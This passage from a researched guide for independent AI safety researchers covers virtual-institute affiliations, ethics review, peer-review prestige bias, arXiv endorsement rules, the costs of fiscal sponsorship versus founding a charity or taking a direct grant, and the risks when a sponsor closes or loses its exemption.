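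For that, the engineer would get an email address, an entry in the scholars' directory, an online community and a vote on how the institute is run. She could list the institute on her papers and keep any other affiliation she had. She would also keep the rights to her work by default, whereas she might have to negotiate for them with a Model A sponsor.

A researcher who joined RIIS 2.0 would not get a job or any money. The institute's *Affiliation Agreement* (March 2026) also forbids members to suggest that it sponsored or approved their research. A reader who sees the institute's name on a paper therefore learns that the author belongs to a scholarly community, but not whether anyone checked the results.

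RIIS 2.0 does not routinely administer grants either, because it is still building the legal and financial systems to do so. In Wagner's thread, Byrnes had named the original Ronin as a nonprofit that could receive grants, but its successor currently can't. The engineer would therefore still need a fiscal sponsor if her funder could pay only charities.

Other virtual institutes have different terms. Theiss Research in California has long administered government grants for scientists, so it is a better place to ask about those grants. IGDORE, the Institute for Globally Distributed Open Research and Education, is based in Sweden. The engineer should ask either one whether it is taking new members, what share of a grant it keeps and whether it will sign a funder's agreement.

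Even with an institute willing to apply, a government grant is unlikely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Broadening the Knowledge Economy through Independent Scholarship*, a policy proposal from the Biden years, explains that US federal agencies support only people at recognised kinds of institution. It adds that agencies often treat virtual institutes as ineligible, and that those allowed to compete lose to better-known institutions. Only 4% of the National Science Foundation's money went to organisations other than companies, universities and federally supported research centres. That figure doesn't account for how many such organisations applied, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap comes from prejudice.

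### Who reviews the ethics of a study?

Independent researchers who only study language models seldom need ethics review, but those who experiment on people may need it and have no obvious place to get it. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) checks that a study protects its participants. Universities have their own boards, but virtual institutes generally don't, according to the Federation of American Scientists. RIIS 2.0 leaves its members to find a board themselves.

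The engineer's lie detector needs no such review, because the only subject is a model. If she then recruits 200 volunteers to read the model's answers and see whether people spot its lies better than her detector does, she is doing research on people, even if the risk to them is small.

US federal rules on human research mainly cover studies that a federal agency conducts or funds, so they may not apply to work under her private grant. State law can go further, as in Maryland, which applies the federal standard to all research on people in the state. Her funder may also require a review. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asks authors in a checklist whether studies of people had whatever approval their country or institution requires.

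A researcher without a university affiliation could pay a commercial review board to do the ethics review of her study. She should get a quote before she applies for the grant, and allow time for revisions. A low-risk survey may qualify for an exemption, but it is safer for her to have the board confirm this than to decide it herself.

It may be cheaper to work with a university researcher whose board agrees to cover her part of the study. The collaborator would normally share responsibility for the research, so this works only if they are a real partner. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a broader version, in which universities would agree to review studies for virtual institutes. Such an agreement would cover all of an institute's members at once, but until an institute has one, its members have to make their own arrangements.

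### Do reviewers favour prestigious institutions?

The best-known evidence comes from WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, randomly split the conference's reviewers into a single-blind group, which could see the authors' names and institutions, and a double-blind group, which could not. Each of the 500 submissions went to two reviewers from each group.

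In the experiment, single-blind reviewers were more likely to recommend a paper if it came from a famous author, a top university or a top company than if a paper of the same quality did not. Quality was measured by the double-blind scores. The table shows the results as percentages for an imaginary paper that would otherwise have a 25% chance of a recommendation.

| The paper has | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a recommendation |
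|---|---|---|
| None of these advantages | 1 | 25% |
| An author from a top university | 1.58 | 34% |
| A famous author | 1.63 | 35% |
| An author from a top company | 2.10 | 41% |

Prestige also affected which papers reviewers wanted to read. Before a conference assigns papers, reviewers bid for the ones they would like to review. The single-blind group bid for 22% fewer papers than the double-blind group, and favoured those from top universities and companies.

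*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) showed that the statistical method behind the 1.58 figure could find bias where there was none. Two double-blind scores are a rough measure of quality. If papers from top universities were better on average, the scores might miss some of the difference, and the analysis would then count the missed part as favouritism. Reviewers also bid for papers, so the assignment wasn't fully random. These problems are a good reason not to treat 1.58 as precise, though they don't show that the reviewers were fair.

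Later studies also found that an author's name affects reviews. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) asked more than 500 researchers to review the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the colleague's. Both authors worked at the same university, so the gap came from personal reputation, and an affiliation wouldn't have closed it.

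Evidence closer to AI safety comes from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that began hiding authors' identities from reviewers in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2022) found that scores for the most prestigious authors then fell. Acceptance decisions changed little, because many of those papers were good enough to get in anyway. The study compared different years, so other changes at the conference could have contributed.

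These results have limited relevance to an independent AI safety researcher. The main machine learning conferences now hide authors' identities during review, so the engineer's affiliation shouldn't affect her scores there. Reviewers can still find out who she is if she has posted the paper online. In a survey of reviewers at two conferences, *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) found that more than a third had searched the web for a paper they were reviewing.

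Much AI safety research never goes through formal review. Researchers post it on preprint servers or on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Readers there choose what to open, so the bidding result may be more relevant than the acceptance odds. A busy reader may well choose a paper from a well-known laboratory over one from a stranger. But forum readers can also see an author's earlier posts and other people's comments, which the WSDM reviewers couldn't.

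The WSDM experiment also compared famous institutions with all the others, so it didn't test whether a small charity's name is better than none. The engineer might get some of the measured advantage if she became a visitor at Stanford, but the experiment gives her no reason to expect the same from Ashgro or RIIS 2.0.

An institutional email address makes submitting to conferences slightly easier. Many conferences take submissions through the website OpenReview, which normally approves new accounts automatically if they use an institutional address. According to calls for papers in 2025, approval of other new accounts could take up to two weeks, so it is safer for researchers without an institutional address to register well before the deadline.

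### Posting a first paper on arXiv

arXiv is the main preprint server for computer science, physics and mathematics, and in 2026 it became harder for newcomers to use. Someone who wants to post in a field for the first time needs an endorsement, meaning that an established arXiv author in the field vouches for them. Until January 2026, an email address from a recognised university or research institution was often enough to avoid this. On 21 January arXiv stopped accepting such an address on its own.

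The change removed part of the advantage that newcomers at universities had over independents. According to *Math Endorsement*, authors in the mathematics section can still get an automatic endorsement if they have both an institutional email address and a paper that a co-author has already posted, so an independent with a personal address doesn't qualify. AI safety papers usually belong in computer science, so the engineer should follow the instructions arXiv displays when she chooses her category.

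If she needs a personal endorsement, she goes through these steps:

1. She starts a submission and chooses a category. arXiv emails her a request that she can forward to an endorser.
2. She looks up recent arXiv papers that her own paper cites. A link below each abstract shows which of the authors can endorse.
3. She writes to one of them, ideally someone she knows, and attaches her draft. arXiv considers it inappropriate to email large numbers of people or to keep asking the same person.
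4. One positive endorsement is enough for that category. Moderators can still reject the paper.

Endorsers should know the author or see the paper, and confirm that the paper suits the field. They don't have to check that the results are correct. But some established authors refuse all requests from strangers because they receive so many, and others want to see a full draft first. Someone with two papers accepted for a programme at AAAI-26, an AI conference, still had to look for an endorser on a public forum.

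The engineer would find it easier to post her paper on arXiv if she had done a fellowship, because a mentor who publishes there could endorse her. The fellowship's name alone wouldn't be enough. If she has an established co-author, the co-author could submit the paper instead.

However, a co-author now has fewer submissions to spare. Boboris (2026) announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv would limit how often anyone can submit, starting on 1 October. arXiv had received 40,363 papers in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, partly because AI tools make papers quicker to write. According to telescoper (2026), the limit is initially two papers a month and applies only to the person who submits. Few independent researchers write more than that, but a professor with a large group might hesitate to use one of their two submissions on an outsider's paper.

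Endorsed newcomers also face closer checks. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, said in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that papers by established authors usually go through unless something raises a concern, while new authors "get a closer look". He added that moderators often know the people involved. A researcher with a good arXiv record may therefore have little trouble after leaving a university, but newcomers still have to earn moderators' trust, even if they have a university affiliation.

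arXiv's computer science section has a stricter rule for review articles and position papers, which argue for a view rather than report new results. Since October 2025, they must pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them (*Attention Authors* (2025)). The rule wouldn't affect the engineer's lie detector paper, but it would apply to an independent researcher's essay on how governments should regulate AI, just as it would if the researcher had an affiliation.

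Some independents consider the endorsement system unfair. In *Open Letter* (2026), one says they disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and that arXiv replied "we cannot make exceptions". The letter proposed letting unendorsed authors submit provisionally, with arXiv staff reviewing their papers. This is one side of the dispute, and the proposal would add work for an organisation that dealt with almost 9,000 support tickets in September. But finding an endorser is harder for an independent with no contacts in the field than for a student who can ask a supervisor.

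Claiming a lapsed affiliation to solve the problem would be a mistake. A 2024 copy of arXiv's *Author Registration* page says that an affiliation should be current in the ordinary sense, as shown by funding, an email address or physical presence, and that misrepresenting it can lead to a permanent ban. If the engineer can't find an endorser, she can post the paper on a forum, on her own website or on Zenodo, the repository where the open letter was published, which doesn't require endorsement.

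### Does a sponsor's name impress funders and employers?

Fiscal sponsors often list credibility among the benefits they provide. They have an interest in believing this, but the argument is reasonable. A sponsor has vetted the project, keeps its accounts and can be held responsible if the money goes missing, which may reassure a donor who has never heard of the researcher.

Affiliation with a sponsor can reassure a funder about how its money is spent. The sponsor can confirm that $100,000 went on salary and chips without knowing whether a researcher's lie detector works. Acceptance by a specialist sponsor that turns down weak research might also be evidence of quality, but only if the funder knows how selective the sponsor is. Acceptance also depends on whether the sponsor has room, so it isn't a clear sign of merit.

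Byrnes wrote in Wagner's thread that a researcher has no reason to use an intermediary if a funder is willing to pay an individual. In his view, the benefits of nonprofit status all go to the donor. He had already won several grants, though, and a first-time applicant might value a sponsor's name more.

Some employers say they look at applicants' work. In 2025, Anthropic's careers page told applicants to put independent research, insightful blog posts or substantial open-source contributions at the top of their CVs. This is encouraging for someone who has spent a year on a grant, but Anthropic's recruiters also see where each applicant has worked and studied, and may still take institutions into account.

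Some funders accept applications from individuals, but an affiliation may still influence their decisions. A funder could test this by hiding affiliations from half of its reviewers, as the WSDM conference did, and comparing the two groups' decisions. No AI safety funder seems to have published such a test. It would be difficult in a small field, where reviewers might recognise an applicant from the project description.

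A sponsor's name alone probably isn't worth thousands of dollars to the engineer. RIIS 2.0 costs only $100, so she could reasonably join for the email address and the company of other scholars. To persuade a funder that her research is good, she would probably do better to ask for a reference from a researcher whose judgement the funder trusts.

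## How much time and money do these services save?

Using a fiscal sponsor instead of founding a charity probably saves a researcher well over 100 hours in the first year, but nobody seems to have measured this. A survey that BERI ran in January 2022 comes closest, but it covered people at universities. If the funder can pay individuals, a direct grant and a good accountant will usually cost less than using a sponsor or founding a charity.

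### BERI's survey

BERI sent the survey to 58 people, including at least one from each of the 14 university collaborations it had then, and 28 replied anonymously. They estimated what would have happened to their projects without BERI's help. On average, they said that:

- 35% of the projects would not have happened.
- 54% would have happened, but more slowly or with more of the respondent's time or effort.
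- 1% became slower or more difficult because of BERI.

That leaves roughly 11% of projects that would presumably have gone just as well without BERI. The 1% figure comes from only 23 answers. Twenty-two people said BERI had slowed none of their projects, and one said it had slowed 20%.

Most of the comments praised BERI's quick replies and simple processes. One respondent doubted they could have set up their organisation without BERI. Another found its advice "generally 90% good" but thought they should sometimes have followed their own intuition instead.

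BERI chose who received the survey and favoured people it had helped recently. It had helped 47 of the recipients in 2021, and it included others because they had worked with it closely before then. People who tried BERI once and gave up were therefore less likely to get the survey. The 30 recipients who didn't reply, more than half the total, may have been less enthusiastic than those who did. If all 30 thought BERI had made no difference, the 35% would fall to 17%.

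BERI also gave each respondent equal weight, however many projects they had, and acknowledged that this was a simplification. If one person had a single project that depended on BERI and another had nine that didn't, the average would be 50%, although only one of the ten projects needed the help.

A bigger problem for independent researchers is that the respondents were comparing BERI with university administration. In a later call for applicants, BERI offered help that is hard to get through normal university channels, such as buying equipment, software and food. An independent researcher can buy these with a credit card. The respondents also got the help free, so they didn't have to consider whether it was worth 7% of a grant. And BERI didn't ask how many hours the help had saved them, so the results can't be converted into a monetary value.

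One respondent lost BERI's support after leaving an organisation because the work no longer qualified. They had to move the work's operations elsewhere and wished BERI could have helped for longer. A researcher who leaves a university group to work on a grant could lose BERI's support and the university's own administrators at the same time.

BERI doesn't seem to have repeated the survey. A 2025 copy of its *Transparency* page lists annual reports and audited accounts, but no later survey. The old results may not describe the service today, because BERI was already working with 37 university groups, with a full-time core staff of two (BERI 2024), and has grown much larger since. No sponsor that takes independent AI safety researchers appears to have published a similar survey, so the best way to estimate what a sponsor saves a researcher is to work out what she would have to do without one.

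### What does it take to found a charity?

Suppose the software engineer wins $80,000 for a year, rather than $100,000, from a funder that can pay only charities. She could avoid a sponsor's fee by founding her own charity. The steps are roughly these:

1. She sets up a nonprofit corporation in her state and appoints a board. In California, people whom the charity pays can't make up half the board, so she would need at least two other directors.
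2. She gets an employer identification number from the IRS and applies for tax exemption.
3. She registers with the state if it requires this of charities that ask for donations. She may also have to apply separately for exemption from state taxes.
4. She runs a payroll with one employee, keeps the accounts and files a return every year.

The IRS has a long application, Form 1023, and a short one, Form 1023-EZ. The short form is for organisations with assets of $250,000 or less and annual receipts of $50,000 or less, according to the IRS's *Streamlining the 1023*. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Form 1023-EZ Streamlined 501(c)(3) Exemption Application* explains that a charity also can't use it if it expects to receive more than $50,000 in any of the next three years.

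| | Form 1023-EZ | Form 1023 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual receipts | $50,000 or less | Any amount |
| Application fee | $275 | $600 |
| Time in which the IRS decides 80% of applications | 22 days, or 120 if it needs to look further | 191 days |

The fees come from the IRS's *How much is the user fee for an exemption application?*, and the accounting firm RSM reports that fees for exempt organisations did not change in 2026. The waiting times are from early 2026. Nonprofit Issues' *How do we acknowledge gifts when IRS hasn’t recognized name change?* (2026) reports that the IRS website listed the 191-day figure on 26 January.

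The engineer's $80,000 is too much for the short form, and a 191-day wait would take up more than half of a one-year project. The wait could easily be longer, since in March 2026 the IRS had not yet assigned a reviewer to applications that arrived after 8 September 2025. According to the IRS's *Applying for exemption*, it can process an application early if the charity would struggle to continue without a pending grant, so the engineer should send the funder's offer with her request. She should also check that the application is complete, because the IRS returns incomplete ones without considering them.

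A new charity with a single funder may also fail to qualify as a public charity. To qualify, an organisation that relies on donations normally has to get at least a third of its support from the public, measured over five years. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 1023-EZ* (2025), grants from government bodies and other public charities count in full as public support, but money from any other donor counts only up to 2% of total contributions.

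If the whole $80,000 came from one family foundation, only $1,600 would count as public support. The engineer's charity would fail the test and probably become a private foundation, which many funders find harder to pay. If $50,000 came from the foundation and $30,000 from a public charity, $31,600 would count, or 39.5%, and the charity would pass. An organisation with between 10% and a third public support may still qualify if it is trying to attract wider support, and it can leave some unusually large one-off gifts out of the calculation. The engineer could avoid this problem by using a sponsor that is already a public charity.

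The work continues after the IRS approves the charity. A charity with receipts of $50,000 or less can file a short electronic notice each year. With receipts of $80,000, the engineer would file Form 990-EZ, which the IRS's *Supporting Statement* describes as the return for organisations with receipts under $200,000 and assets under $500,000. In the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, the IRS estimated that for 2023 the notice took an average of 5 hours and Form 990-EZ took 64. It estimated that a private foundation's return took 53 hours but cost an average of $1,900 in accountants' bills and other expenses, compared with $500 for Form 990-EZ.

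A charity whose accounting year matches the calendar year must file its annual return by 15 May (IRS, *Topics for tax-exempt organizations ahead of May 15*, 2026). It must file even while the IRS is still considering its application for tax exemption. A charity that doesn't file for three years in a row automatically loses its exemption.

### The break-even for an $80,000 project

A Model A sponsor charging 7% would take $5,600 of the $80,000. If the engineer works 2,000 hours a year and the whole grant pays for her time, each hour is worth $40. The fee would pay for 140 hours, or three and a half weeks, of her research.

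But founding a charity costs money too. The table compares three options for her first year: a sponsor, her own charity, and a direct grant with an accountant. It leaves out differences in tax and benefits.

| | Model A sponsor | Own charity | Direct grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor fee at 7% | $5,600 | none | none |
| Application for exemption | none | $600, 87 hours | none |
| Charity's annual return | none | $500, 64 hours | none |
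| Board and state filings | none | $100, 20 hours | none |
| Payroll and bookkeeping | none | $900, 48 hours | none |
| Liability insurance | In the fee | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Dealing with the sponsor | 30 hours | none | none |
| Her own tax return and records | $160, 8 hours | $160, 8 hours | $1,500, 24 hours |
| **Total** | **$5,760, 38 hours** | **$3,260, 227 hours** | **$2,500, 24 hours** |
| **Total with her time at $40 an hour** | **$7,280** | **$12,340** | **$3,460** |

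The 87 hours is an average based on an estimate in an old IRS notice that 80,000 applicants would spend a total of 6,936,420 hours a year on the two forms. The long form alone probably takes more than the average. The figures for state filings, payroll, insurance, the accountant's bill and time spent with the sponsor are illustrative, so she should put in her own quotes before relying on the totals.

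Using the sponsor costs $2,500 more in cash than founding a charity, so it has to save her at least 63 hours to be worth it. In this example it saves 189 hours. Founding a charity would be cheaper only if she valued her time at less than about $13 an hour. Even a 10% fee wouldn't change the result in the first year.

The comparison is much closer in the second year. She has already completed the application, and the board and state filings might take 10 hours instead of 20. If she also spends 10 fewer hours on the sponsor, the sponsor costs $3,100 more than her own charity and saves her 102 hours. The break-even point is 78 hours saved, so the sponsor is still ahead, but by less than $1,000. However, the 64 hours for the annual return is an average over many kinds of organisation, and a charity with one grant and one employee might need only 20. Her own charity would then be cheaper from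 the second year, counting the value of her time.

A larger budget also favours the charity, because a sponsor's fee grows with the grant and most of the paperwork doesn't. If the funder added $40,000 for renting chips, the 7% fee would rise to $8,400. Her own charity would then be about $1,800 cheaper than the sponsor in the second year, even counting the full 64 hours for the return.

For a one-year project, though, founding a charity makes little sense. She would spend the first half of the year waiting for the IRS, then have to close the charity, give any remaining money to another one and file a final return. Founding one could make sense for someone who expects several years of funding and may want to hire people, but even that person could start with a sponsor and apply to the IRS in the meantime.

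### What do a sponsor's rules cost?

The table does not account for delays the sponsor may cause to the research. A Model A sponsor may have to approve purchases, contracts, travel, events and new staff. It may also require projects to use its own expense software, which can suit its accountants better than the people submitting receipts.

Sponsors have good reason to review contracts carefully, because a lawsuit over one Model A project could take money from the sponsor and harm every other project it hosts. Their review also protects the engineer from other projects' mistakes, but she may have to wait while the sponsor examines an ordinary agreement for renting chips.

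Sponsors reply that new projects lose little by this. A founder with dozens of other decisions to make is usually better off with adequate systems now than with ideal ones in six months. If a rule doesn't fit the project, the founder and sponsor can often compromise. If they can't, the founder at least learns what to do differently once the project becomes independent.

This argument is more convincing for a new organisation than for someone who works alone. The engineer has no hiring process to design or travel policy to write, so ready-made systems save her less. But she also makes fewer decisions that need approval. In most months the sponsor would only have to run her payroll and pay a cloud computing bill.

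At the $40 hourly rate, she would have to lose roughly 126 hours to delays in the first year, or just over three weeks of full-time work, before her own charity became the better choice. In the second year, about three days would be enough. Only time when she can't work counts, so she may lose very little time to a week's delay if she can write up results while she waits for a purchase.

It is hard to say how often sponsors cause serious delays. Almost nobody in BERI's survey reported any, but BERI doesn't control the budgets of the university groups it helps, so the survey is weak evidence about sponsors that do. An applicant can ask a sponsor's current projects how long their last three purchases took to approve. Their answers would be better evidence than the sponsor's own estimate.

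### When is a direct grant cheaper?

A direct grant with an accountant is the cheapest of the three options when the funder can pay the engineer personally and she doesn't need an employer. In the table, it costs less than half as much as the sponsor and takes less of her time.

IRS (2024) estimates that people whose tax returns include business, rental or farm income spend an average of 24 hours and $620 on them, including record-keeping. Other filers spend an average of 8 hours and $160. By these figures, a grantee who leaves a salaried job would spend about 16 more hours and $460 more on taxes each year. The table includes $1,500 for the accountant because a first grant raises unusual questions. The sponsor would be cheaper only if the accountant's bill exceeded about $5,300.

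A Model C sponsor would save her almost no paperwork, so she would have to pay both the sponsor and the accountant.

The direct grant loses much of its advantage if she wants to employ an assistant, because she might then spend as much time on payroll as the charity's founder does. The need for a work visa or the cost of family health cover could also make a sponsor the better choice.

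## What happens when a provider closes or loses its charitable status?

If a sponsor closes in an orderly way, its projects usually get several months to move their money elsewhere, but they may lose most of it if the sponsor has already spent it. Under Model A, the sponsor owns the software engineer's fund, signs her contracts and employs her, so the sponsor's problems affect her however well she runs her project. Under Model C, she risks only the money the sponsor hasn't yet paid her, and a direct grant avoids the risk altogether.

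### Losing the tax exemption

A sponsor can lose its tax exemption and stay open. Blue Marble Space, a young nonprofit run by early-career researchers, lost its 501(c)(3) status in or shortly before April 2013. It had sponsored the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which studies threats to civilisation, since November 2011. GCRI relied on private donors and foundations that look for that status, so the loss left GCRI in a difficult financial position. GCRI praised Blue Marble Space and did not say why it had lost its status.

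GCRI considered staying, founding its own charity or finding another sponsor. It reviewed many sponsors and joined Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, which had about 100 projects, because this was the fastest way to regain charitable status. Its research continued as before. The main changes were new reimbursement forms and a different name on donors' cheques.

The effect on the engineer would depend on how much of her grant the sponsor had already received. The sponsor could normally keep paying her from that money, because it would still have to use it for the donor's purpose. But if a donor-advised fund sent $50,000 after the sponsor lost its exemption, the charity that runs the fund could owe $10,000 in tax unless it closely monitored the spending. The charity would probably hold the payment until she had a new sponsor.

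### Closing in good order

Open Collective Foundation (OCF) was sponsoring more than 600 projects when it announced on 28 February 2024 that it would dissolve. Strode (2024) explained in *ANNOUNCEMENT* that OCF had tripled in size during the pandemic without building the systems to support that growth. In an email to its projects, OCF added that it couldn't sustain its complex services and the fees it paid to the company that ran its software. The email also set the deadlines in the table. The last column shows how they would have affected the engineer if OCF had employed her.

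| Deadline in 2024 | Time after the announcement | Effect on the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March, last donations | 16 days | OCF can't accept a grant payment due in April |
| 30 June, last day for employees | Four months | Her salary stops, even if she has money left |
| 30 September, last day to spend or transfer money | Seven months | Another charity must have the rest by now |
| 31 December, OCF dissolves | Ten months | None, if she has already moved |

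OCF still had its projects' money. Strode (2024), in *Dissolution Update For Collectives*, told the projects that their online balances were accurate and that the money was safe and federally insured. The first assurance mattered more, because deposit insurance covers the failure of a bank, not overspending by a sponsor.

Even so, moving was hard. More than 200 projects asked for help finding a sponsor, according to *Fiscal Hosting Options*, a list of possible sponsors compiled by the software company Open Collective. Players Philanthropy Fund offered to take projects immediately and waive its fee on the initial transfer. But Open Collective warned that it had not necessarily vetted the sponsors on its list, so projects had to check them in a hurry. In October, Acuay and Westdijk (2024) reported in *An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors* that many projects had found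 new sponsors or become charities, while many others had shut down.

Climate Justice Hive, a project in Colorado, became a sponsor itself. The group wrote in *Please support our new Fiscal Sponsorship Program* (2024) that OCF's closure had left it unable to accept donations. It approached the sponsor that two of its partners used, but that sponsor was changing its focus and the partners needed a new one too. The Hive got its own tax exemption in July, four months after OCF's last day for donations, and began sponsoring other local groups.

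The Meridian Institute's closure affected AI safety more directly. Meridian was a US nonprofit consultancy that also sponsored other organisations. It administered the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million for research on the safety of advanced AI. Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May that it had run out of money because it had less work coming in and funding for US nonprofits had become harder to get. It planned to lay off most of its staff, transfer the organisations it sponsored to other sponsors and close by the end of September.

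The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took over the AI Safety Fund. According to its *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum has managed the fund directly since Meridian's announcement in June. It announced new grantees that December. The fund's backers already had an organisation that could run it, but a researcher with one grant would normally have to find a new sponsor herself.

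People who rely on a provider only for an affiliation have less to lose. When the original Ronin Institute dissolved in September 2024, it shut down or gave up its email, website hosting and online workspace. A scholar who logged in to a conference website with an institute email address would have had to switch to another address. RIIS 2.0, incorporated on 23 April 2025, bought the old web address but is not the institute's legal successor. Former members have to apply again, and RIIS 2.0 tells them not to list the old institute as a current affiliation. This left them without either affiliation for at least seven months. RIIS 2.0 does not explain why the original closed.

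### When a major donor collapses

Effective Ventures was two linked charities, one in the United States and one in Britain. They sponsored CEA, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and several AI research groups. One of their donors was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and its founder was later convicted of fraud. A bankrupt company's estate can sometimes reclaim money the company gave away, so Effective Ventures risked having to repay a large sum.

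The two charities paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Effective Ventures said that all of this money had either come from FTX or been set aside for the settlement with the original donor's support. Other donors' gifts to its projects were therefore safe, but Effective Ventures could not give that assurance until about a year after the bankruptcy.

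The British charity, EV UK, paid about $4.2 million of the total. In *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the Charity Commission for England and Wales found that EV UK's trustees had acted quickly and properly to protect its money. But it also found that the charity had not followed or regularly reviewed its financial policies as its income grew, and had no dedicated finance team until 2022. Two trustees had roles connected to FTX's philanthropy, though the inquiry found no evidence that they had acted against the charity's interests.

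In December 2023, Effective Ventures announced that all its projects would become independent, because the crisis had shown the drawbacks of keeping so many under one legal structure. It expected this to take one to two years. Giving What We Can (2024), which encourages people to donate to charity, announced its independence on 31 August 2024. The Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) gives later dates for others, including 15 November 2024 for the Centre for the Governance of AI and 28 February 2025 for Forethought, which studies the transition to very capable AI. The process still wasn't finished when the trustees signed the accounts in January 2026.

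80,000 Hours completed its move on 31 March 2025. It says it had to set up a nonprofit company to run its services and a charity to receive donations and own its intellectual property, each with its own board (80,000 Hours, 2025). It gained more control over its systems and staff benefits, and its users saw no interruption. That was sensible for an organisation with its own staff, but the engineer would have no use for two legal entities and seven board members. It would make more sense for her to look for another sponsor.

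### When the money is gone

Donors' restrictions on their gifts generally still apply when a charity is in financial trouble. In a bankruptcy, money held in trust for a project can be safe from the sponsor's other creditors, but only if someone can still identify it. If the sponsor has mixed the project's money with its own and spent it, there may be none left to recover.

The engineer would also have trouble claiming the money herself. A Model A project can't sue its sponsor because it isn't a separate organisation. The state attorney general, and sometimes a donor, can act to protect charitable money. The engineer could claim her own unpaid wages, which rank ahead of most ordinary debts up to a limit. Under Model C, she might have a claim under her grant agreement, but other creditors could still be paid before her.

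The San Francisco Parks Alliance sponsored more than 80 community groups. Its leaders admitted that it had misspent at least $3.8 million of restricted money on operating costs, according to KQED. The groups said they had lost more than $1.7 million they had raised. KQED reported that most of this money came from individual donors. City officials opened a review in May 2025 (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney David Chiu and Controller Greg Wagner launch public integrity review*, 2025).

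The groups had little warning. The Alliance's chief executive told city supervisors that he had seen no reports separating restricted from unrestricted money until after June 2024, when the organisation realised it was in crisis. The director of the city's port, an Alliance partner, told the same hearing that nobody had informed the port (Mission Local, 2025).

The Federation of Neighborhood Centers in Philadelphia used one group's money to pay another's bills for years, until it could no longer make up the deficit, according to Thaddeus Squire, whose organisation was helping with the closure (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The Federation's new chief executive blamed poor management and denied any embezzlement. A financial review found that 24 active projects had lost $426,081, an average of about $17,750 each. WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’* also reports a campaign's figure of $719,812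 across 62 organisations.

Local donors may replace some of the losses. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Squire's organisation recommended a relief fund, like the one set up in San Francisco, that would repay projects in full or pay each the same percentage of its losses. If such a fund covered 40% of losses, an engineer who had lost $50,000 would get $20,000. She couldn't count on one, though, because donors would have to choose to pay for the same work twice.

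Sometimes almost nothing is left. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that the head of the International Humanities Center, a California sponsor that collapsed around the end of 2011, admitted it owed at least $1 million and had only $10,000. None of these three sponsors specialised in AI safety, but an AI safety sponsor that pools its projects' money could fail in the same way.

### Jobs, health cover and visas

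A sponsor that closes can't keep employing the engineer, even if another charity agrees to take her fund. The new sponsor has to hire her, and she may have a gap in pay. She may also lose her health plan. Employees who leave a job can often pay to stay on the employer's plan, but not if the employer stops offering health coverage altogether. She might then need a marketplace plan.

A researcher on a work visa has much less time. Since January 2017, US rules have normally given people with H-1B, O-1 or TN status up to 60 days after a job ends to find another employer, change status or leave, or less if their permission to stay runs out first. An H-1B worker can usually start a new job once the next employer files a petition, while someone on an O-1 or TN needs approval first. If the old sponsor was exempt from the annual H-1B limit, the new one should be too.

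Under a closure like OCF's, such a researcher would have had four months' notice plus the 60 days. If payroll stopped overnight, she would have only the 60 days, and finding a sponsor willing to petition could take longer than that. She should contact an immigration lawyer as soon as the sponsor announces it will close. For a J-1 researcher at a university, losing a fiscal sponsor is mainly a funding problem.

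### Dependence on a few people

A small sponsor can also run into trouble when one person leaves. BERI, for example, was recruiting a deputy director in 2026 and wants that person to succeed its executive director, Elizabeth Cooper, in the long term. It expects the deputy to be able to run the organisation alone within one to two years. The job includes approving card payments, processing reimbursements and preparing for the annual audit, so a sudden departure could delay payment of projects' bills as well as strategic decisions.

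BERI is planning for this while its director is still there, which is a good sign. But it is willing to train the deputy in nonprofit accounting and fiscal sponsorship on the job, so the deputy may not be a full backup at first. An applicant can ask any small sponsor whether at least two people can run payroll and make bank transfers, and whether someone outside the staff could step in.

A provider that is closing may also be short of staff. OCF kept only two employees to help its 600 projects move, and one left in June, three months before the final transfer deadline.

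### What to check before signing

The engineer can start by using the IRS's free online search tool to check whether the sponsor's tax exemption is current. She should then ask for the sponsor's latest audited accounts and look for any note about whether it can continue as a "going concern", meaning that it expects to stay in business. EV UK's auditor used such a note to draw attention to the charity's planned closure.

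She should also compare the money the sponsor could spend soon with the money donors have restricted. EV UK's accounts show how.

| EV UK, £ million | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and other current assets, minus short-term debts | 26.49 | 11.74 |
| Restricted funds | 27.83 | 11.67 |
| Difference | −1.34 | 0.06 |

In June 2024, EV UK would have had to sell property to hand over all its restricted funds at once. It had £16.8 million in fixed assets, including a manor house it had used for events, so the need to sell doesn't mean it had misspent the funds. But property can be slow to sell and may lose value. EV UK later reduced the house's value in its accounts by £8.6 million, and sold it in November 2025 for about £6 million.

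A sponsor's total reserves can also mislead. In June 2025 EV UK reported reserves covering about 12 months of operating costs, twice the minimum in its policy, but nearly all of that money was restricted. Its free reserves were £62,563, or roughly two days' costs. That was less alarming for a charity closing with its donors' support than it would be for one taking new projects.

Accounts also go out of date. EV UK's auditor signed the June 2025 figures in February 2026, more than seven months later. The engineer should ask the sponsor for a recent one-page statement of its cash and restricted funds, and ask whether its board sees one every month. If the sponsor can't produce the statement, she should look for another sponsor.

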